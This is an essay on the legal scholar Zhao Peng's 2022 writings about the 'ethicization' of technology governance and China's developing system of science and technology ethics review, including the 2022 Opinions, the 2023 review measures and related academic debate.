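# Zhao Peng on the "ethicization" of technology governance and China's science and technology ethics review

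## Zhao Peng and China's turn to ethics in governing technology

Zhao Peng (赵鹏) is a scholar of administrative law and risk regulation at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. In 2022 he published two articles about how technology governance, which had long dealt with physical dangers such as those to health and the environment, had begun to address effects on human agency, social rules and values as well. Zhao calls this widening "ethicization" (伦理化). Its most tangible product in China is ethics review, in which a committee examines a research project and can approve it, require changes or refuse it on ethical grounds. Rules requiring this review applied first to hospitals, then to universities, research institutes and companies, and now also cover some AI research.

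### Zhao's work and the two articles

Zhao took his law degrees at the university where he now teaches, finishing his doctorate in 2009. By the time he went to Harvard Law School as a visiting scholar in 2015, he had written more than a dozen articles on food law and the theory of risk regulation, according to *Peng Zhao*, a profile by the Petrie-Flom Center, the health law and bioethics centre that hosted him. He had also advised the health ministry on amending the Food Safety Law and the science ministry on its rules for laboratory animals. At Harvard he studied American food and drug law, and a health law workshop got him interested in the regulation of research on human subjects. Back in China he began a state-funded project on the oversight of life sciences research. He therefore came to research ethics as an administrative lawyer, used to asking who has the power to stop an activity.

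Zhao shows the same habit in his other work. In *Reflection on Punitive Damages from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, he treats punitive damages as a response to the failures of administrative regulation. He argues that private claimants then bring too many suits and exploit badly drafted rules, so lawmakers have to coordinate private enforcement and state regulation carefully. Journals from 2022 list him as a professor at his university's Institute for Rule of Law Government. By October 2026 he was its director, according to Legal Daily's report (2026) on a lecture he gave to officials in Inner Mongolia.

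Zhao wrote the earlier article, *The Ethical Dimension of Science-Technology Governance and Its Legalization* (2022), with Xie Yaowen, then an assistant professor at the same university's institute of law and economics. It appeared in *Academic Monthly* (学术月刊, pages 91 to 104) on 20 August. Zhao wrote the second, *The Legal Implications of the "Ethicization" of Technology Governance* (2022), alone. It appeared in October in 中外法学, the journal of Peking University Law School, on pages 1201 to 1220. Both articles concern the role law should play once technology governance extends to values, on which people disagree and change their minds. This includes how ethical norms relate to legal ones and how the law should intervene.

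### Ethics review before 2022

China developed its ethics review in medicine. The main text was the *Measures for the Ethical Review of Biomedical Research Involving Humans* (2016), which the National Health and Family Planning Commission, then the health ministry, published as its Order No. 11. It took effect on 1 December 2016. Medical institutions could not do research on people without setting up an ethics committee. Each committee needed at least seven members, including both men and women, people from biomedicine, ethics, law and sociology, and people from outside the institution.

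The committee read the research plan and the consent form before work began. It checked, among other things, whether the risk to participants was reasonable given the expected benefit, whether the consent form was complete and easy to understand, and whether the researchers had conflicts of interest. It also checked whether the project risked a public outcry. More than half of all members had to agree to a decision, and the committee had to give reasons. After approval, at least two members followed the project to see whether the researchers kept to the plan.

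This system protected research participants. Its six principles covered informed consent, control of risk, participation free of charge with expenses repaid, privacy, compensation for injury, and special protection for groups such as children and pregnant women. They did not cover people whom a technology affects years later, as users or bystanders. The measures also applied only to "medical and health institutions", so a computer science department or a software company had no duties under them.

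The limits became plain in November 2018, when He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. His employer was not a medical institution, and provincial investigators later found that he had forged his ethics approval. Mei and Sun (2025), in *Reflecting on the Ethical Governance of Human Genetic Enhancement from the Standpoint of Responsibility*, write that the case made people see the need for responsible innovation. Cao, Wang and Lyu (2023), in *The Basic Constitution and Practice Consideration of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology*, argue that most of China's earlier ethics norms set no penalties and that this encouraged research that broke them, including the gene editing of the twins.

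That is slightly too strong for the 2016 measures, which did have a chapter on liability, though its penalties were light. An institution that did research without a committee and ignored an order to set one up faced a fine of up to 30,000 yuan (roughly 4,000 US dollars). A researcher who started work without approval faced an order to correct the violation, public criticism or a warning, and discipline at work. Any heavier penalty had to come from other laws.

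China made repairs at several levels. In 2019 the Party leadership approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission to coordinate ethics governance across all fields. The Civil Code, in force from January 2021, added clauses on clinical trials and on research with human genes and embryos. *Issues and Strategies for the Modernization of Biotechnology Ethical Governance in China* (Wang Xiaoli, 2024) counts these clauses among the main legal advances. A revision of the Science and Technology Progress Law, in force from January 2022, added ethics duties for research bodies generally. Government departments also issued rules for investigating research misconduct. As Cao and colleagues point out, these rules first listed "violating research ethics norms" as misconduct without making clear which norms were covered. A revision in August 2022 narrowed the offence to getting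 an ethics approval by fraud or forging one, so a researcher who never applied for approval would seem to fall outside the wording.

### The 2022 Opinions

On 20 March 2022 the state news agency Xinhua published *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) (the "2022 Opinions"), a joint document from two General Offices, one under the Communist Party's Central Committee and the other under the State Council. These offices serve the Party leadership and the cabinet respectively, and their joint documents are at about the highest level of Chinese policy papers. Science ministry officials presented it as China's first national guideline on the subject in Xinhua's *Sci-tech ethics guideline to effectively prevent risks* (2022).

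The document opens with a definition. Science and technology ethics are the values and norms of conduct that people must follow in research, technology development and other such activities. Five principles come next:

- Advance human wellbeing, which includes economic development, people's livelihoods and the environment.
- Respect the right to life. Researchers should avoid harm to physical and mental health, respect dignity and privacy, and secure participants' right to know and to choose.
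- Persist in fairness and justice, with respect for differences of religion and culture and without discrimination.
- Control risks rationally, so as to prevent misuse and dangers to social, public, biological and ecological security.
- Maintain openness and transparency, which covers disclosure of work that raises major ethical issues and "reasonable participation" by the public.

This list includes both physical dangers and effects on values, which Zhao treats as separate concerns. Only the second principle has much in common with the 2016 medical rules.

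There are also five requirements for how to govern, separate from the principles. The first is "ethics first" (伦理先行), which means preventing problems at the source by applying ethical demands throughout research and development. The other four are compliance with laws and regulations, "agile" adjustment of norms as risks change, attention to China's own conditions, and international cooperation. The science ministry's draft of July 2021, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), had all of these except the requirement about law. The drafters added it within the following eight months, with a call to "accelerate" the development of a legal system for ethics governance.

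Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies have the main responsibility for managing ethics in their own research. Each should set up an ethics committee as its circumstances require and let it work independently. In the English translation of the Opinions, a committee is compulsory for institutions that work in areas such as life sciences, medicine and AI, "or" whose research touches ethically sensitive areas. The Chinese sentence has no "or" and reads more naturally as requiring a committee only when an institution works in one of those fields and its research is sensitive. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Norms of Science and Technology* (2022) also ties the duty to sensitive content. On that reading, an AI company doing routine engineering does not need a committee.

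Every project needs either an ethical risk assessment or a review. If it involves people or laboratory animals, a committee must approve it, and an institution without a committee must commission another institution's. The national commission is to list activities of high ethical risk. Institutions must register these activities, and outside experts check the committee's findings on them. A project with foreign partners must pass review in each partner's country.

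The sanctions are broader than in 2016. Authorities, funders and employers can order a researcher to stop, take back funding, withdraw honours, cancel professional certifications and temporarily bar the person from government-funded research. Party members are also subject to Party discipline.

The operative parts mention AI three times, always alongside life sciences and medicine: in the clause on committees, in a plan to write ethics norms for specific fields, and in a passage on legislation. In the legislation passage, the two offices call for research on new laws for the three fields during the 2021–2025 five-year plan, and for turning important ethics norms into laws and regulations "in a timely fashion". They do not explain how to choose the norms or what happens to an ethical norm when it becomes a legal one. Zhao's two articles address much the same problem.

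Philosophers were also reading the document closely in the same months. Ji (2022), in *On the Innovation of the Governance over Ethics in Science and Technology*, interprets it as a shift from the professional morals of researchers and engineers to the ethical problems of new products in use, a view close to Zhao's. Meetings on the subject multiplied, and editors at the journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* wrote of an academic "upsurge" in their note preceding Wang Tianmin and Gao Jianzhu's *The New Spirit of Ethical Governance under New Forms of Technological Alienation* (2022).

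### How binding these documents are

Chinese legal documents form a hierarchy, and a lower one may not contradict a higher one. The Opinions stand outside it.

| Kind of document | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Civil Code; Science and Technology Progress Law |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Regulations on human genetic resources (2019) |
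| Departmental rule (部门规章) | A ministry, by formal order | Health ministry measures of 2016 |
| Normative document (规范性文件) | A ministry or other authority, usually by notice | Science and technology ethics review measures of 2023 |
| Party and State Council policy document | The two General Offices | The 2022 Opinions |

A statute binds everyone, courts apply it directly, and it can create any kind of penalty. A ministry's departmental rules must carry out a statute or a State Council measure, and judges may disregard them if they conflict with higher law. The only penalties these rules can create are warnings, public criticism and modest fines, which partly explains the 30,000 yuan figure. A normative document ranks lower still and cannot create administrative penalties, although an institution that depends on a ministry for money or licences will usually comply with one. Cao and colleagues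 attribute the weak effect of the research misconduct rules to this low rank.

Documents titled "measures" (办法) can belong to either of the two lower kinds, so the title alone does not establish a document's rank. The health ministry issued its 2016 measures by order, as a departmental rule. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023) through a notice with an ordinary document number, so the later and much broader text has the lower rank.

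A policy document such as the Opinions is an instruction passed down the chain of command, and officials and Party members who ignore it risk their careers. Lower levels respond by writing their own versions. By July 2022, Jiangxi province's innovation office had issued its *Implementing Opinions on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022), which set up a provincial ethics commission and made the province's science department responsible for the commission's daily work. The Party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2022) followed in October with a version for the academy's institutes. However, the Opinions alone give no official the power to fine a private company. Their passage on sanctions refers to punishment "in accordance with law", so another text must supply the legal basis.

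China has no dedicated AI statute. The national legislature put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

### The order of events

The Opinions appeared in March 2022, and Zhao's articles in August and October of that year. Neither abstract mentions the Opinions, and Zhao had been working on research oversight since 2016, so the articles should not be read simply as commentary on them. The 2023 Measures are dated 7 September 2023 and were made public on 8 October. They cite the Science and Technology Progress Law and the Opinions as their basis and repeat the five principles. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued trial measures on ethics review and services for AI (the 2026 AI Measures). Zhao wrote both articles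 before either set of review rules existed, so anyone who judges those rules by his framework is applying it, not reporting what he said in 2022.

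## Why technology governance came to include ethics, and what Zhao asks of law

In the abstract of his October 2022 article, Zhao starts from a change in what technology governance deals with, criticises a common way of thinking about technology, names three difficulties and ends with a proposal for law. He covers each step in only a sentence or two and gives no examples, but other Chinese scholars writing about the same problems give many.

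### From physical harm to effects on values

Zhao uses "ethicization" to mean that technology governance now considers effects on agency, social rules and values, as well as its older concern, physical harm. Agency (主体性) means people's standing as subjects who think and decide for themselves.

The worry about agency is easiest to see with AI. Li Zhengfeng and Liu Yaoyao, who study science and society at Tsinghua University, write in *Governance of Science and Technology Ethics Must Grasp the New Features of the New Technological Revolution* that machines used to replace people's limbs and now replace their heads, which upsets the master-servant relation between people and technology. In *If AI Thinks in Our Place*, a column for the overseas edition of People's Daily, Wang Meihua (2026) reports that many teachers fear students who hand their essays to AI will lose the ability to think independently.

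Guo Li and Shang Bowen (2023), of Peking University Law School, give an example about social rules from finance. *Responding to the "Collingridge Dilemma"* describes how financial firms profile their customers and then offer them very different prices and quality of service, so a customer can no longer assume that the next person gets the same terms. On values, *Toward Bioconstitutionalism*, an essay on gene editing by Zheng Ge (2019), a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, quotes the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Beck thought that in vitro fertilisation had made life and death, once obvious categories, uncertain and open to alteration.

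These effects are hard to regulate. An agency can measure a contaminant in food and set a limit, but it has no comparable unit for a loss of independence. People who agree on every fact about a technology may still disagree about whether to accept it.

### Technology and its use

Zhao next criticises a method that separates a technology from the conduct of the people who use it. Under this method, engineers and expert agencies check that the technology works and is safe, and ordinary law punishes anyone who misuses it. This suits a kitchen knife better than a recommendation algorithm, because the algorithm's designers have already chosen what it should maximise and users act within that choice. In their August article, Zhao and Xie argue explicitly that law should stop treating technology as a neutral tool and recognise that it carries values. Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026) go further in *The Possibility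 of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms*, arguing that AI shapes both what its users perceive as moral and how they behave.

Zhao then calls for governance that is moderately more democratic and more "socialized" (社会化), meaning open to society, not state-owned. The abstract omits the reasoning that leads to this call, but it is easy to reconstruct. If a design settles questions of value, its designers and the experts who approve it are deciding how other people will live. Their technical skill gives them no special authority to do that, so the people affected have a claim to be heard.

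Guo and Shang find a similar fault in technology assessment, a practice dating from the 1970s in which experts use models, forecasts and scenarios to estimate a technology's effects. Its practitioners assume that more technical knowledge brings better prediction, and they make expert judgement the only standard. Zhao's word "moderate" (适度) suggests that he would keep the experts and also include people other than experts. The abstract leaves open how many he would include and what power they would have.

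### Three difficulties

Zhao sees difficulties in opening up governance, one of which is the uncertain relation between technology and society. The same product can have different effects depending on who uses it and what habits form around it, so nobody can predict its effects from its design. Early on, gains are also easier to see than harms. Guo and Shang, drawing on the American legal scholar Edward Parson, point out that the gains from an innovation tend to be expected, specific and private, while its harms tend to be unexpected, scattered and collective. A firm that expects to profit will therefore argue for the product from the start, when the people it will harm may not yet know they will be affected.

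Zhao also notes that broadening decision-making is difficult, and Zheng's essay shows why. Specialists deliberate in jargon that outsiders can barely follow, and a closed group of peers tends to confirm its own opinions. Even the people institutions bring in as a check can lose their independence. Ethics committees usually sit inside hospitals, and Zheng thinks that bioethicists who work with doctors for years become part of the medical profession. He prefers national bodies such as the French ethics committee, founded in 1983, which advises on life sciences and health. By his count it has 40 members, of whom 19 hold their seats for their knowledge of ethics and 16 come from research institutions. It is more independent than a hospital committee, but still far from representative of the general public.

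The remaining difficulty is that ethical positions vary between people and change over time, and technology is one of the things that change them. Guo and Shang credit this last point to a 2021 article by Xie and Zhao, who observed that new knowledge and new ways of interacting keep reshaping a society's values. A legislator who turns today's majority view into a detailed rule may therefore impose it on people who never shared it, and may find in ten years that the majority has changed its view. In *Research on Adaptive Mechanisms of Ethical Review of Science and Technology* (2026), Ma Jie identifies the same problem in ethics review and proposes that reviewers use reflective equilibrium, a philosophical method of continually revising particular judgements, general principles and background theories in light of one another. Approval would then no longer be a one-off check.

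### What law should do

Zhao first warns against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to it. He wants law to guard against deterministic behaviour as well as deterministic thinking. An official who treats a product's arrival as settled and considers only how to reduce the harm is behaving deterministically, even if he does not believe in determinism.

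Determinism and the neutral-tool view disagree about whether technology controls people or serves them, but in practice both leave its design unquestioned. The philosopher Liu Dachun argues in *Ethical Reflection on Modern Technology* that people who hold either view are evading their own responsibility.

Zhao writes that law should also provide an "institutional environment" for people's capacity to adapt to new technology. At the end of the abstract, Zhao calls for continuous dialogue and adjustment between the instrumental value of technology and society's system of values, so technology must sometimes change too. Read alone, the point about people adapting could be mistaken for determinism.

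Zhao divides law's role between two stages. During research and design, law should set principles and procedural requirements that build ethical considerations into the work. Researchers would then pursue what he calls a compound technology-ethics inquiry, asking whether a thing is worth making in this form while they work out how to make it. Once a technology is in use, law should regulate it "responsively", by adapting rules to its effects as they appear. (In English-language regulatory theory, "responsive regulation" usually refers more narrowly to the escalating sanctions an agency applies when a firm refuses to cooperate.) Ji reads the 2022 Opinions as having a similar scope, moving from reacting to harm towards governing the whole process from source to application.

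These difficulties are the reason for choosing principles and procedures over detailed rules. If effects are uncertain and values change, a legislator can more safely prescribe who must ask which questions, and when, than prescribe the answers. *The Legal Nature of AI Ethics* (2024) reaches a related conclusion by comparing AI ethics with biomedical ethics. It argues that norms for AI have to be technically possible to embed and more specific to their setting, with procedures that follow the technical process.

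Guo and Shang describe in detail how Singapore has tried something similar in finance. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for financial firms that use AI. It then worked with 27 industry institutions on a review framework called Veritas, which began with fairness in banks' credit scoring and marketing. A firm rates its AI system as low, medium or high risk and answers questions that depend on the rating. An assessor checks the answers against the principles and sends comments, and the system's owners and developers make changes. The review is voluntary, but the authority, as supervisor, can still judge the firm's conduct. Zhao's abstract does not mention Singapore, but Singapore's general principles and fixed sequence of questions are close to what he asks for upstream.

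### An illustration: a companion chatbot

To take an example that is not Zhao's, a company might plan a chatbot that acts as a friend or romantic partner. Reviewers concerned only with physical risk would check whether it might encourage self-harm, and a privacy lawyer would check where the conversations go. The chatbot could pass both checks and still change what its users expect of other people, because it never tires of its users and needs nothing in return.

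Zhao's approach would make the developers face this while they can still easily change the design. Suppose they train the bot to maximise the time users spend talking to it. A reviewer should ask what the bot will do when a lonely user tries to say goodnight, and whether it may claim to be hurt. The reviewer should also ask about children, and whether the bot should sometimes encourage a user to call a friend. The team would have to record its answers and reasons, and hear from people outside the company, perhaps a child psychologist and some former heavy users of similar products. Chinese rules now provide an occasion for such questions. Under the draft AI measures, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, organisations that create AI models must set up an ethics review committee or outsource the work.

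The downstream questions are about how operators and users behave. An operator might sell the bot to schoolchildren, or charge users to "repair" a relationship that the bot has threatened to end. A user might give it the voice and personality of a former girlfriend without her consent. Regulators could set age limits or ban emotional pressure to pay, and a court could treat the imitation as a violation of the woman's rights. If complaints then showed that many users could not stop using the bot, the designers should be told, and they might drop conversation time as a training goal. Without this feedback, the two stages would be separate controls, which would recreate, in another form, the separation that Zhao criticises.

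### Zheng Ge's case for separation

Zheng would divide the work differently, because he argues that the usual model of risk regulation confuses factual risks with ethical disputes. He would have specialist agencies handle technical questions, such as whether gene editing cuts DNA in the wrong place and whether doctors can correct the damage. He calls this "scientific administration". For disputes about ends, such as whether anyone should edit embryos to improve healthy children, he proposes "democratic administration", which means building consensus through transparency, public participation, a part in shaping international standards and better ethics review.

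Zhao therefore argues that gene editing for treatment and prevention should go ahead under supervision if the risks are controllable and the results verifiable. He would confine editing to the laboratory when its purpose is contested, nobody can control its risks and its effects may take generations to show.

Much of the essay supports Zhao. Zheng mainly objects that scientists write their own rules. In 1975 more than 140 experts, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most research on recombinant DNA should continue under safeguards. Forty years later, two of the organisers held a similar meeting on gene editing, with much the same result. Zheng also objects that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, accepted heritable editing in 2018 on condition that it serves the future person's welfare and does not deepen social division.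 He attributes this position to scientists' self-interest, which seems harsh, since both conditions are ethical. His preferred model is Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990, in which elected legislators made it a crime to alter the human germ line for reproduction but allowed some laboratory work.

Zheng and Zhao disagree less than it first appears. Zhao objects to separating a technology from its use, whereas Zheng separates questions of fact from questions of value, and a person could consistently hold both positions. They disagree about who should handle questions that involve both fact and value. Zheng criticises a 2019 Chinese draft regulation for asking ethics reviewers whether the risk to research participants is reasonable given the expected benefit, a judgement he would leave to specialists in the field. But specialists can only estimate the size of the risk. How much risk a participant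 may bear for the sake of future patients is a question of value, and so is much of what a reviewer would ask about the chatbot, such as when attachment becomes dependence. Zheng's own rule for the laboratory also combines a contested purpose with uncontrollable risk, so even his proposal does not keep fact and value separate.

Zheng exposes a weakness in Zhao Peng's upstream stage. Developers who conduct an ethical inquiry into their own product are in much the same position as the scientists at Asilomar, but with more money at stake. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law scholar at Beihang University, offers a workable middle position in *Model Classification and System Connection of Artificial Intelligence Science and Technology Ethics Review System*. He treats ethics review as a judgement of whether a project is reasonable, distinct from a safety risk assessment, and would have the authorities use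 both results when they decide what measures to take. This keeps it clear who made which finding, as Zheng wants, while recognizing that the final decision is partly technical and partly moral. For a few acts that a legislature can define in advance, such as implanting an edited embryo, Zheng's proposal of public debate followed by a statute still seems better than reviewing each project.

### Can upstream review know enough?

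In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is difficult and expensive. The upstream review in Zhao's scheme takes place at the early stage, when people know least about the effects.

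Guo and Shang apply the dilemma to finance. Chinese banks adopted large-scale data analysis to improve their services, but many could not manage the data. In the first eight months of 2022, regulators fined 24 of them more than 47 million yuan (about 7 million US dollars) for failing to protect personal financial information. The time for learning is also shrinking. The telephone took more than thirty years to reach a quarter of American households, while the internet took seven to reach a quarter of the population.

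Late control is possible but can be crude. Guo and Shang describe financial regulators who watch a new product without acting and then suppress it altogether. Their example is the sale of new digital tokens to the public, which seven Chinese authorities declared illegal in 2017. In 2021, ten authorities outlawed the whole business of trading virtual currencies.

Zhao's abstract does not mention Collingridge, but we can infer a possible reply from his reliance on procedure. He could say that a committee cannot forecast how a million people will respond to a companion chatbot, but does not need to. It can see that the developers chose conversation time as a goal, ask them to justify the choice, and require them to watch for particular signs of harm and keep the goal easy to replace. This reading fits Zhao and Xie's description of an "ordered" procedure of ethical reflection that produces guidance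 with some binding force. Downstream regulation would then deal with whatever the reviewers missed.

This reply addresses ignorance better than entrenchment. A record of early doubts will not by itself make a popular product easy to change, and a company with millions of paying users will resist. The procedure has to continue after launch, and someone must be able to order a change before it becomes too difficult. Guo and Shang want repeated review so that regulators can correct or suspend a financial product partway. The reply also assumes that reviewers review products properly, but Zhao Jingwu finds that ethics review in China is often a formality, and a committee that only stamps forms will learn nothing about a chatbot before or after launch.

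## How ethical norms acquire binding force

In their August 2022 article, Zhao Peng and Xie Yaowen ask how law should intervene in ethical questions about technology. They consider China's arrangements for ethics governance far from mature.

Zhao Peng and Xie see technology as carrying values, so they want law to deal with its design as well as its misuse, but only "moderately" (适度). They think law should establish an orderly procedure for ethical reflection, and that this reflection should lead to guidance on conduct, with the guidance having "a certain" binding force (一定约束力).

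The phrase could mean several things. A funder could write the guidance into its grant contracts. A regulator could let researchers depart from it if they gave reasons, or a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful researcher would have done. In each case, the guidance would have consequences even if no official could fine a researcher simply for ignoring it. The abstract does not specify which is meant, and it describes each of the three routes to legalization in only a phrase. The account below therefore relies on existing Chinese institutions that fit these descriptions.

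### Three routes to legalization

One route is institutionalized ethical deliberation (制度化的伦理商谈). Chinese translators use the same word, 商谈, for "discourse" in the work of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and reasoned discussion. The abstract does not mention Habermas, but the idea fits Zhao Peng's call for more democratic governance. Members of institutions' ethics committees and of the national and provincial ethics commissions would deliberate, joined by outsiders such as patients or users. They would decide on a single project or issue a reasoned opinion on a whole kind of technology.

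An ethics committee's decision on a project is binding when researchers cannot lawfully start without its approval. They then have to answer the committee's questions whether or not they share its ethics. Hospitals have long worked this way, and Huang (2024), in *The History and Functions of Science and Technology Ethics Committees*, describes China's wider system of ethics review as mandatory too. For clinical trials of new drugs, devices and treatments, China's Civil Code makes an ethics committee's consent a legal condition. An opinion on a whole kind of technology does not bind anyone in this way until somebody turns it into a rule.

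Under a multi-level system of conduct rules (多层次行为规范体系), legislators, ministries, professional associations and individual institutions would each write norms, and how binding a norm is would depend on who wrote it. Bodies outside government can also impose sanctions. An association can expel members who break its code, and a university can discipline its staff.

An ethical norm can also become criminal law. In 2003 the science and health ministries issued ethical principles for work on human embryonic stem cells, which prohibited researchers from implanting embryos they had used in research but set no penalties. When a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui in December 2019, it convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because the criminal code had no offence that dealt directly with editing embryos and implanting them. An amendment in force from March 2021 created one, with up to seven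 years in prison for the most serious cases. Zheng Ge had wanted the public to debate such questions before the law settled them, but in this case a scandal did much to prompt the change in the law.

Drafters can also give force to a low-ranking norm by referring to it in a higher-ranking document. Article 3 of the 2023 Measures requires researchers to comply with the law and with "science and technology ethics norms", so a code that was only advice gains some official weight. But the article does not list these norms, so researchers may not know which codes count. Cao and colleagues found the same problem in the early rules on research misconduct.

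The remaining route Zhao Peng and Xie describe is state-regulated self-regulation (受国家规制的社会自我规制), a close match for what German administrative lawyers call *regulierte Selbstregulierung*. The state requires institutions and professions to police themselves and supervises the results. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) describes the existing Chinese system similarly, with institutions' responsibility for reviewing their own work at its core. Institutions produce internal rules, decisions on projects and records that an inspector can read. Researchers obey because their employer controls the project, and the employer obeys because the authorities can withhold funding or order it to correct its practice.

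The main argument for this arrangement is that the people who run laboratories know what goes on in them, while a ministry cannot follow thousands of laboratories itself. But those people may also want a project to succeed. Under Article 4 of the 2023 Measures, an institution must provide its committee with staff, offices and money, so the committee depends on the body whose work it may have to stop. *Factors Affecting the Quality of Ethical Review of Biomedical Research* lists a poor understanding of independence and lax scrutiny of conflicts of interest among the causes of weak review in China. Supervisors therefore have to check how well a committee decides as well as whether it exists. The 2022 Opinions provide for this in high-risk research, where outside experts check a committee's findings.

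### Zhao Jingwu's narrower view of review

Zhao Jingwu argues that an ethics committee's finding is a moral judgment about whether a piece of research is reasonable, because the committee applies social norms of ethics, which nobody has a legal duty to follow. He thinks uncertainty about this has left the scope, standards and procedure of AI ethics review vague.

The best argument for his position is that giving a committee's ethical judgments the force of law can in effect let a few appointees impose rules on researchers that no legislature has debated. A committee might, for example, refuse a project because it would weaken human dignity, when no law defines dignity for this purpose. If the refusal is treated as advice to the people who must decide, the committee can still speak frankly about matters the law does not cover, and an official with legal powers remains answerable for any order.

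Zhao still sees value in review, because a committee can look at unexpected uses of AI early and notice those that may damage personal dignity before anyone has a legal claim. He also wants better procedures for reporting findings to developers and getting them to correct faults. The biomedical article on review quality supports him on one point, as it lists reviewers' failure to see that they are making a moral judgment as one reason for poor review. Reviewers who think their job is to check that a file is complete will probably miss problems with the experiment.

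Zhao Jingwu would require committees only in sensitive fields and have review cover three situations: new ways of applying AI, projects with significant and abnormal ethical risks, and the work of technology companies that act as "gatekeepers" by controlling access to a service many others depend on. Including the last category is sensible, because a routine change by a very large platform can affect more people than a daring university experiment.

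Article 4 of the 2023 Measures already sets much the same limit on compulsory committees. Unlike the drafters, Zhao wants a clear distinction between an ethics committee and an ethics *review* committee. The drafters use one name for both, with "review" in brackets: 科技伦理（审查）委员会. The same body could therefore advise a company on its general ethics policy and decide whether a particular project may proceed, although the two jobs require different degrees of independence.

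Zhao's account is weakest where it connects a committee's ethical judgment to its consequences. If officials routinely stop every project that a committee considers unreasonable, the committee's opinion works as a veto, and calling it a moral judgment makes little difference to the researcher. Zhao acknowledges that scholars still question the committees' legal nature and have not agreed on how law could strengthen a constraint that is weak by design.

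### Li Xueyao's conditions for turning AI ethics into law

Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compares AI ethics with biomedical ethics in his 2024 article *The Legal Nature of AI Ethics*. He wants ethical principles to become compliance work that people can carry out, predict and even calculate. He calls this process "juridification" (法化), a term from the sociology of law that he considers more precise than "legalization".

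Li connects the existing ways of doing this with three schools of moral philosophy. Deontologists, who judge acts by duties and rights, tend to argue for new rights, particularly rights of personality (in Chinese law, rights such as those over one's name, likeness and privacy). Consequentialists judge acts by their results and prefer soft law and new regulatory tools, which officials can change if the results are bad. Virtue ethicists look to character and rely on the ethics of a community, such as a profession.

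Soft law in this scheme resembles the lower levels of Zhao Peng and Xie's system of conduct rules, and professional ethics resembles their self-regulation. New rights have no obvious counterpart among their three routes. This matters because a person wronged by a technology can enforce a right in court without waiting for a committee or ministry to act, whereas deliberation and self-regulation rely on institutions to act first.

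Li then borrows the idea of the "nature of the thing" (事物本质), according to which lawmakers can derive some requirements from the characteristics of what they regulate. From the comparison with medicine he draws three conditions for AI:

- Developers must be able to embed the moral rule in the technology. "Do not discriminate" has to become something an engineer can test, such as a limit on the difference in error rates between groups.
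- The rule must depend more heavily on context than a medical one. Face recognition that unlocks its owner's phone raises different questions from the same software watching pupils in a classroom.
- The procedure must follow the technical process. A medical committee can read one protocol before a trial, but an AI team makes decisions that matter when it collects data, trains the model, tests it and updates it after release.

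(The examples are illustrations, not Li's.) Li's conditions address a fair complaint from developers, that penalties for violating vague principles punish people who could not have known how to comply. But if lawmakers applied the condition on embedding strictly, it would exclude some of the questions that led Zhao Peng to write about ethicization. An engineer can cap the hours a user spends with a companion chatbot, but cannot settle in software whether a company should sell artificial affection to lonely people at all. Li's conditions therefore work better as a test for detailed technical rules than for everything a committee may consider.

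### Why Peng Chengxin wants legal backing

Li's colleague Peng Chengxin, a civil lawyer, makes a more general case in *On the Legal Governance of Digital Ethics* (2026). He argues that digital law needs basic ethics to have a legitimate foundation, and that digital ethics needs legal institutions to take effect. An article on giving legal form to the ethics of algorithms (算法科技伦理法制化的逻辑证成与建构进路) supports the second point. It finds that written codes on algorithms have clear aims but fail in practice because they carry little outside constraint.

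Zhao Peng proposes writing "beneficence" (向善, literally "towards the good") into the purposes of legislation and requiring trustworthy means. Those who develop or use an algorithm would have to disclose it and explain both the algorithm and its possible effects on people's rights and interests. The duty to explain is the stronger part of the proposal, because a court would find it much easier to decide whether a company gave an explanation than whether it was beneficent.

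His reasoning also differs from Zhao Peng's. Peng thinks that digital society has the same basic values as life offline, and that its ethical risks come from violating a universal respect for the equality and freedom of persons. Zhao Peng emphasises that ethical positions vary and change. Peng's view implies that legislators already know the main principles and can write duties from them directly, while Zhao Peng's implies that they need a continuing procedure for finding out what people can accept. Both could be right about different questions, since few people defend secret discrimination by an algorithm but many disagree about artificial companions.

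### Whether a refusal is an opinion or a legal act

These positions differ on the force of a committee's refusal. Suppose a university's committee refuses a project to train an AI system to detect depression from students' messages. On Zhao Jingwu's account, the committee has given a moral opinion, and someone else must decide what to do about it. On Zhao Peng and Xie's account, the refusal could itself have some binding force because it comes from a procedure established by law. They do not say in their abstract whether this would make the refusal a legal act, meaning a decision that itself changes what the researcher may lawfully do.

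The distinction between an opinion and a legal act matters most for appeal. A researcher can argue with an opinion, ask the university to overrule it or seek a second one, but should be able to demand reasons for a legal act and challenge it before an independent body. China's Administrative Litigation Law allows suits against government bodies and against organisations that exercise administrative power under a statute, regulation or departmental rule. In 1999 a Beijing court let a student, Tian Yong, sue his university for withholding his diploma, reasoning that the state had given universities the power to award diplomas.

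The researcher could try the same argument, but the 2023 Measures are a normative document, which ranks too low to give the university public power. The Science and Technology Progress Law does require institutions to conduct reviews, but the university could reply that this is a duty to manage its own research and gives it no such power. The argument is weaker still against a private company's committee, and an employee there could probably rely only on labour law and the company's internal procedures.

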